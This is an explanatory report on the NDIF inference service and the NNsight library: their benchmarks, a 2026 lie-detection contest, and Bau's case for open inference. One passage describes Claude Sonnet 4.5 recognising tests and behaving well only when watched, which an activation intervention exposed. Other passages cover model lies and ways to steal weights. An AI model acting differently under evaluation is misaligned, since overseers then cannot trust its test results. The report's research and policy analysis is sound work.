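NDIF keeps one copy of a model in memory for all users. In the 2025 version, requests ran one at a time, without reloading the weights between them. An intervention applied only to the request that included it, so one person's edit could not affect another's results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to later combine several users' requests in a single run.

Users take turns, so they have to wait. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users on one GPU, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable.

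The paper compares NDIF with a cluster node on which researchers load the model themselves. The test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another as in the Louvre example, on a batch of 32 prompts. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Step | Own node | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preparing the model | 5.99 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One patching run | 0.33 | 1.00 |
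| Llama 3.1 70B | Preparing the model | 43.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One patching run | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves the loading time but adds a delay to every run. By these figures, a researcher with a suitable node would finish sooner on that node than on NDIF after about 9 runs with the small model, or about 114 with the large one. NDIF is therefore faster for short experiments, but this matters less than the access it gives to the many labs that have no such node.

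Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, distributes a model's layers across volunteers' computers. In the paper's tests, it was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary text generation but much slower for interventions. To change an activation in Petals, users must download it, edit it on their own machine and send it back, whereas NDIF edits it where the model is running.

Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, also runs experiments next to the model, but it lets researchers run any code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered this unsafe on a shared model, and Garçon gives each user a separate copy. An intervention graph is easier to control because it is a list of operations instead of a free-form program.

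### NNsight from 0.5 to 0.8.4

NNsight has since moved away from recording a graph. According to NDIF's guide to the library, as of April 2026, it extracts the researcher's code from the block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, it waits for the model to compute that output and then receives the actual vector. Under the old design, it received a placeholder for a value not yet computed.

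This makes experiments more like ordinary Python, but researchers must now write their steps in the order the model reaches the layers. It also removes some of the graph's protection. If the service runs users' own code, it needs other safeguards against the risk attributed to Garçon in the 2025 paper.

Many of the other changes concerned speed. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), version 0.5.13, from December 2025, rebuilt the connection to vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, so that interventions also work on models spread over several GPUs. Version 0.5.14, from January 2026, added a display that shows users whether their remote job is waiting, running or finished.

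In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens*, a competitor to NNsight. In a test that collected activations from 1,000 generated texts on one GPU, it was 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3. A preliminary test of NNsight's next version found no difference in speed on one GPU, but NNsight took 1.9 times as long on four. The institute's team ran these tests on the cluster for which it had optimised its own tool, and did not test NDIF's remote service. vLLM-Lens is less flexible than NNsight because it works only with the vector that passes from layer to layer, while NNsight can also access values inside the layers.

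Version 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026, works with any PyTorch network and has built-in support for Hugging Face models, image generators and vLLM. It can process several prompts in one pass, with separate interventions for each. It also includes instructions for AI coding agents, so researchers can ask an agent to write their experiments.

### Reading a layer's guess

A short experiment in this version asks what GPT-2 would answer if it stopped halfway through its calculation:

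```python
import nnsight

prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
gpt2 = nnsight.TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with gpt2.trace(prompt):
    middle = gpt2.transformer.h[6].output
    scores = gpt2.lm_head(gpt2.transformer.ln_f(middle))
    guess = scores[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(gpt2.tokenizer.decode(guess))
```

The script first loads the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The model splits the prompt into 10 tokens and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. The line that defines `middle` takes these vectors as they leave the seventh layer, numbered 6 because Python counts from zero. The next line skips the remaining five layers and applies the model's last two steps. `ln_f` rescales the vectors, and `lm_head` turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. `argmax` picks the token with the highest score at the end of the prompt,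 and the last line prints it as text.

Researchers call this technique the logit lens. The example on the download page for NDIF's *nnsight* library uses `h[-1]` instead of `h[6]` and prints "Paris". Because `h[-1]` is the last layer, that version only repeats what the model already does. Running the code for each layer shows where Paris becomes the leading answer. A wrong guess in an early layer does not prove that the information is missing, because the layer may hold it in a form that the model's final steps cannot decode.

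The experiment only reads from the model. To intervene, the researcher could add a line such as `gpt2.transformer.h[6].output[:] = 0`, which sets the layer's output to zero, and see how the final answer changes.

### The service in late 2026

NDIF is free to use. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, gives four examples of available models: Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also load other open models on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved during training). The 2024 plan was to use NCSA's new DeltaAI cluster, but NDIF now says it uses Delta, another NCSA cluster, with nodes of H200 GPUs and older A40s.

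Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware. The NSF-funded computers are for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who do not write code can run experiments through Workbench, a web application.

The home page also reports more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations. The citation count doesn't measure how many studies used the service, since a paper can cite NNsight after running it locally or only discussing it. The lab's own study of lookbacks did use the service.

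### A contest in lie detection

In 2026 NDIF hosted a contest on how much better a model's lies can be detected with access to its internals. NDIF organised it with Cadenza Labs, a research group that studies lie detection, and the funder Schmidt Sciences. One of the organisers was Peter Hase, who had led the 2023 test of causal tracing.

In the contest's first phase, teams produced datasets of lies told by models. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for proposals from March, offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend and a further $15,000 for a dataset that met the agreed specification. Nine teams contributed, according to the contest's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false, and the organisers inferred a model's beliefs from the answers it gave consistently when it was not under pressure to lie. From 29 June to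 26 July, other teams competed for $50,000 in prizes by building lie detectors that ran on NDIF.

Detectors were entered in two tracks, black-box and white-box. Black-box detectors could use the conversation, query the suspect model and query a smaller, trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models had 27 billion to 120 billion parameters. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector, according to EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led both tracks for most of the month.

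EleutherAI's black-box method asked the trusted model to answer the user's question itself and then judge whether the suspect's reply was deceptive. The white-box version added the suspect's rating of its own honesty, taken from its output probabilities. In some cases it also added a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it points in one direction. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement, so guessing gives 0.5.

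On the public validation data, EleutherAI's detectors scored 0.926 without the internals and 0.945 with them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest statements, rose more, from 83.2% to 89.0%. On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97. A hidden test set was to decide the final ranking, but the organisers had not announced those results when EleutherAI published its account.

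So access to the internals helped only a little. Many of the lies were claims that another model could check, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta, and this favoured black-box methods. One of the two validation sets was also too easy, as the organisers' black-box baseline scored 0.961 on it. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about lies that another model can't check. But when EleutherAI later tried five of its white-box probes on a wider range of datasets, each one rated lies as more honest than true statements on at least one dataset.

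### Bigger models and closed ones

The largest model that NDIF names on its home page dates from 2024, and open models have grown much larger since. NVIDIA's developer catalogue, *Models*, lists Mistral Large 4 at a trillion parameters. The model uses only 52 billion of them for any one token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, that would take two H200 nodes.

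Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 would cut this to about 0.5 TB, which fits on one node. The UK institute's team has done research at this scale, using vLLM-Lens to test lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 across four nodes with four GPUs each. But a shared service has to reserve that hardware for as long as the model stays loaded, and each of those nodes could otherwise run several smaller models.

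NDIF does not have access to GPT, Claude or Gemini because their owners do not release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could run the same kind of system on their own servers without releasing the weights. Bau has since developed this idea into a policy proposal.

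## Bau's case for opening model internals, 2023 to 2026

Bau was calling for a national deep inference service before NDIF existed. His CV lists a March 2023 retreat talk titled "AI Safety and the Need for National Deep Inference infrastructure". Later that year he co-wrote a workshop paper arguing for public AI as an alternative to regulation. He set out his own proposal in July 2024, two months after NSF announced the grant for NDIF.

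In the 2024 memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau criticizes both usual ways of releasing a model. Closed services shut out independent researchers, so knowledge of the largest systems stays inside a few companies. Open weights allow outside scrutiny, but the developer can never recall them. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to stop them because so many copies existed.

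Bau judges both approaches by resilience, which he defines as a sustained ability to adapt to challenges nobody anticipated. Safety tests mostly check for problems their designers already have in mind. Bau wants many outside scientists to keep studying models after release, so that someone is equipped to explain new kinds of failure when they appear. The Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* adds the political aim of a culture in which people expect to control AI and have the right and responsibility to do so.

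### How open inference would work

Bau's alternative builds on structured access, a 2023 proposal by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager to give outside researchers controlled access to the most advanced models. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) call his version open inference. It provides access to a model's internal calculations as well as its outputs, and they call this access computational transparency.

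The owner keeps the weights and the details of training. Outsiders can read and change activations during a run. They can also fine-tune the model remotely and obtain gradients, which measure how much a small change in one value would affect the output. As on NDIF, their code runs on the same system as the weights, and they download only the results.

Bau also wants neutral hosts that don't own the models they run, with NDIF as the first. He points out that companies building on a large model are reluctant to give their data and ideas to its developer, who may become a competitor.

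| | Closed service | Open weights | Open inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Outputs | Weights, activations and outputs | Activations, gradients and outputs |
| Can they alter the calculation? | No | Yes, on their own computers | Yes, on the host's computers |
| Can they copy the weights? | No, barring theft | Yes | No, if the safeguards work |
| Can the owner recall the model? | Yes | No | Yes |

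Once the owner of a closed model withdraws or updates it, outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments on the old version, whereas anyone who saved a copy of an open-weight model can still check a result years later.

### The appeal to the White House

The 2025 white paper responded to a White House request for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. Bau wrote it with Tom McGrath, co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann, co-founder of the nonprofit AI auditor Transluce, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. It focuses on American dominance, whereas the memo had emphasised resilience. Bau and colleagues argue that the leading AI firms will be those that understand their models, just as leading drug companies rely on biochemistry instead of guesswork.

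They also draw a comparison with AOL, which tried to control access to the internet and lost out to companies such as Google and Amazon that helped people make sense of the open web. But Google and Amazon relied on openness elsewhere while keeping their own server software secret, so their success is not evidence that a developer gains by opening its own system.

The paper's argument is stronger when it turns to knowledge that people do not yet have. Researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. This shows that people can learn from a model's internals, at least in a game with fixed rules, though it does not show that the lessons led to the championship.

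Bau and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Federal agencies should provide sustained funding for interpretability research and for services such as NDIF.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set up a working group on standards for interpretability and control.
- NSF and the departments of energy and defense should build computing resources dedicated to interpretability.

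Bau runs the service named in the first recommendation, and McGrath and Schwettmann lead organisations in the same field, so all three had an interest in the outcome. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, a policy fellow adopted the NIST idea as a way to develop measures of interpretability, while acknowledging that such measures might be premature. The fellow also proposed that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. Unlike the white paper's recommendations, this would give developers a commercial reason to act.

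*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a similar argument about national leadership without citing Bau. Public money remains scarce. By one estimate the paper quotes, the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a public-private programme that gives researchers computing power and data. A national commission had called for $32 billion of federal AI research outside defence by 2026, but actual spending has been about a tenth of that.

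Bau and colleagues also warned in the white paper that American secrecy was helping China. Research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own reasoning models. They wrote that Meta was the only US company releasing large models openly.

That last claim now needs qualifying because OpenAI has since released open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20B, which NDIF serves. Whether Meta is still alone depends on what counts as large, since gpt-oss-20B has about a twentieth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers can now download trillion-parameter open models, including Kimi-K2.5 from China and Mistral Large 4 from France.

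### Do auditors need the internals?

Bau's memo cites *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which he co-wrote, as evidence that closed interfaces hold back safety research. He describes the paper as a survey of the kinds of research that such interfaces hinder.

In Anthropic's standard tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it detected one. An outside auditor who saw only its outputs might have accepted the 0% result. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a vector linked to test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts the episode.

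The lab's own audits are weaker evidence on this point. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) examined whether DeepSeek R1 lacked information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or withheld it, and found that the model contained detailed information about them. The model also produced lists of subjects to avoid, including Taiwanese independence, though Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet understand how these lists relate to its behaviour. They praised DeepSeek for releasing the model in a form that allowed the audit, and called for the same scrutiny of every model, regardless of country.

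In a larger study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list the topics that a model refuses to discuss, including ones its developer may not know about. They first tested their method on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data are public. The method found 83% of the 36 topics the model was trained to refuse, compared with 77% for simply asking the model. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that simple questions had missed. Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained this model to remove the censorship and found no sign of it on a fixed test, but the researchers still found such refusals in a compressed version of the retrained model.

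Both studies show why outsiders should examine models, and why fixed tests are not enough. But the method works through text and doesn't need activations or weights, and Rager and colleagues also used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. An auditor could do this kind of work on any service that allows enough control over the text, so the method does little to support the case for opening model internals.

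### What developers would gain

Open inference depends on companies agreeing to it, unless governments require it. In his memo, Bau argues that companies would benefit commercially, because outside programmers who can inspect and adjust a model will trust it more and invest more in products built on it. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a company that gained this way.

Open inference carries risks for a company. Outsiders may publish embarrassing findings or use interventions to weaken a model's safeguards, since the Anthropic experiment shows that a single vector can change how often a model misbehaves. A host could watch for such attempts and block them, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Open inference is therefore safer than open weights, but it still adds risk for a company whose service is closed.

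Developers seem to want interpretability for themselves. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire.

In November, OpenAI gave selected outsiders access by private agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Bau's co-authors McGrath and Schwettmann helped to found two of the four organisations.

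Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the agreement. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use several models, at least one unreleased, read their raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment. It may not publish results about unreleased models, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

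In some ways this goes further than open inference, which would not include internal tests or records of training runs. But the terms do not mention reading or changing activations, and a university lab cannot apply. The private arrangement also disappointed critics. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

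Bau has put his case to developers directly. His CV lists a talk called "A Third Way for AI", which he gave to Anthropic's interpretability team in April 2025.

### Whether download limits would stop copying

A company would probably worry first about theft of the weights. Bau proposes forbidding it by contract and capping downloads to slow it down. If the cap is tight enough, copying a very large model would take months or years even with the combined bandwidth of all users, and a watchful host would notice.

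If copying a trillion-weight model (2 TB) had to take a year, all users together could download no more than about 5.5 GB a day. An activation of 16,384 numbers, the size in Llama 3.1 405B, is about 33 kilobytes, so the daily limit would cover some 167,000 of them. Causal tracing would fit easily within the limit because each run returns only a few probabilities. But a thousand researchers who wanted to save activations and study them on their own computers would get about 167 each a day. Bau's answer is to do the analysis on the host's machines and download only the conclusions.

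A thief might also accept a less precise copy of the same model, which at four bits per weight would take three months to copy at that rate. A cap on downloads does not stop a competitor from training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Competitors can do this with closed services too, but activations and exact probabilities would probably make it easier.

NDIF's record can't show whether the safeguards would work, because anyone can already download the models it hosts, so nobody has a reason to steal them. If the weights were secret, a single flaw in the system that runs users' code could leak the whole model, and the owner could not get it back. Bau and colleagues write that open inference "precludes copying", but the evidence supports at most their claim elsewhere that it minimises the risk.

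### How much anyone can understand

Access is useful only if researchers can make sense of what they see, and the white paper is very confident that they can. It concedes that interpreting AI will be harder than creating it. But it argues that people can always open a model and inspect its calculations, which they cannot do with a smarter human opponent, so with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". This conclusion does not follow from access alone, because a researcher can have every number in a calculation and still find no explanation short enough for a person to follow.

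Bau has been more cautious in the press. In an article excerpted in Northeastern Global News' *David Bau in the Press*, he says recent findings are evidence that "the black box is not totally opaque".

The DeepMind team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In its 2025 post, it dropped this as its own goal, writing that even near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach", though it did not rule out success with more time and investment. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features that people can hopefully name. The team had predicted that classifiers built on such features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

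The team now prefers projects with a measurable test of success, such as removing a model's awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a summary of a talk by the team's leader, Nanda (2025), reports that a simple change to the activations did this better than more complex methods. This weakens the white paper's claim about complete understanding but supports the case for access, because even a partial understanding can expose a misleading safety test if someone can reach the activations.

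Bau replied at a workshop in December 2025 and published the talk as *In Defense of Curiosity*. He sorts his lab's goals into three groups: catching deception, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. He agrees that the first is the most practical but considers the second the most important. The talk mainly defends the third. Bau argues that Galileo had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky, and that AI now gives science a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart.

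A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the great questions of his time and was not just idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles suggest, since the DeepMind post also allows curiosity-driven projects as long as researchers check that they are making progress. Bau's reply explains why people should want to understand AI but does not address the DeepMind team's doubts about whether complete understanding is possible.

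*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Goodfire researcher Cammarata, is more hopeful about that. It challenges superposition, a common explanation of why single neurons are so hard to interpret. According to this explanation, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, and researchers have to separate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that the best-known examples were misread. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% were.

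Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how broadly one defines a job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the argument particularly interested Altman during the talks with Goodfire.

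If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a model's neurons directly, which would make access to activations more valuable. But knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them produce an answer together. Bau's group had to run interventions to learn whether the tree and door units in its image generators affected the images, and researchers would have to do the same for the neurons in Qwen.
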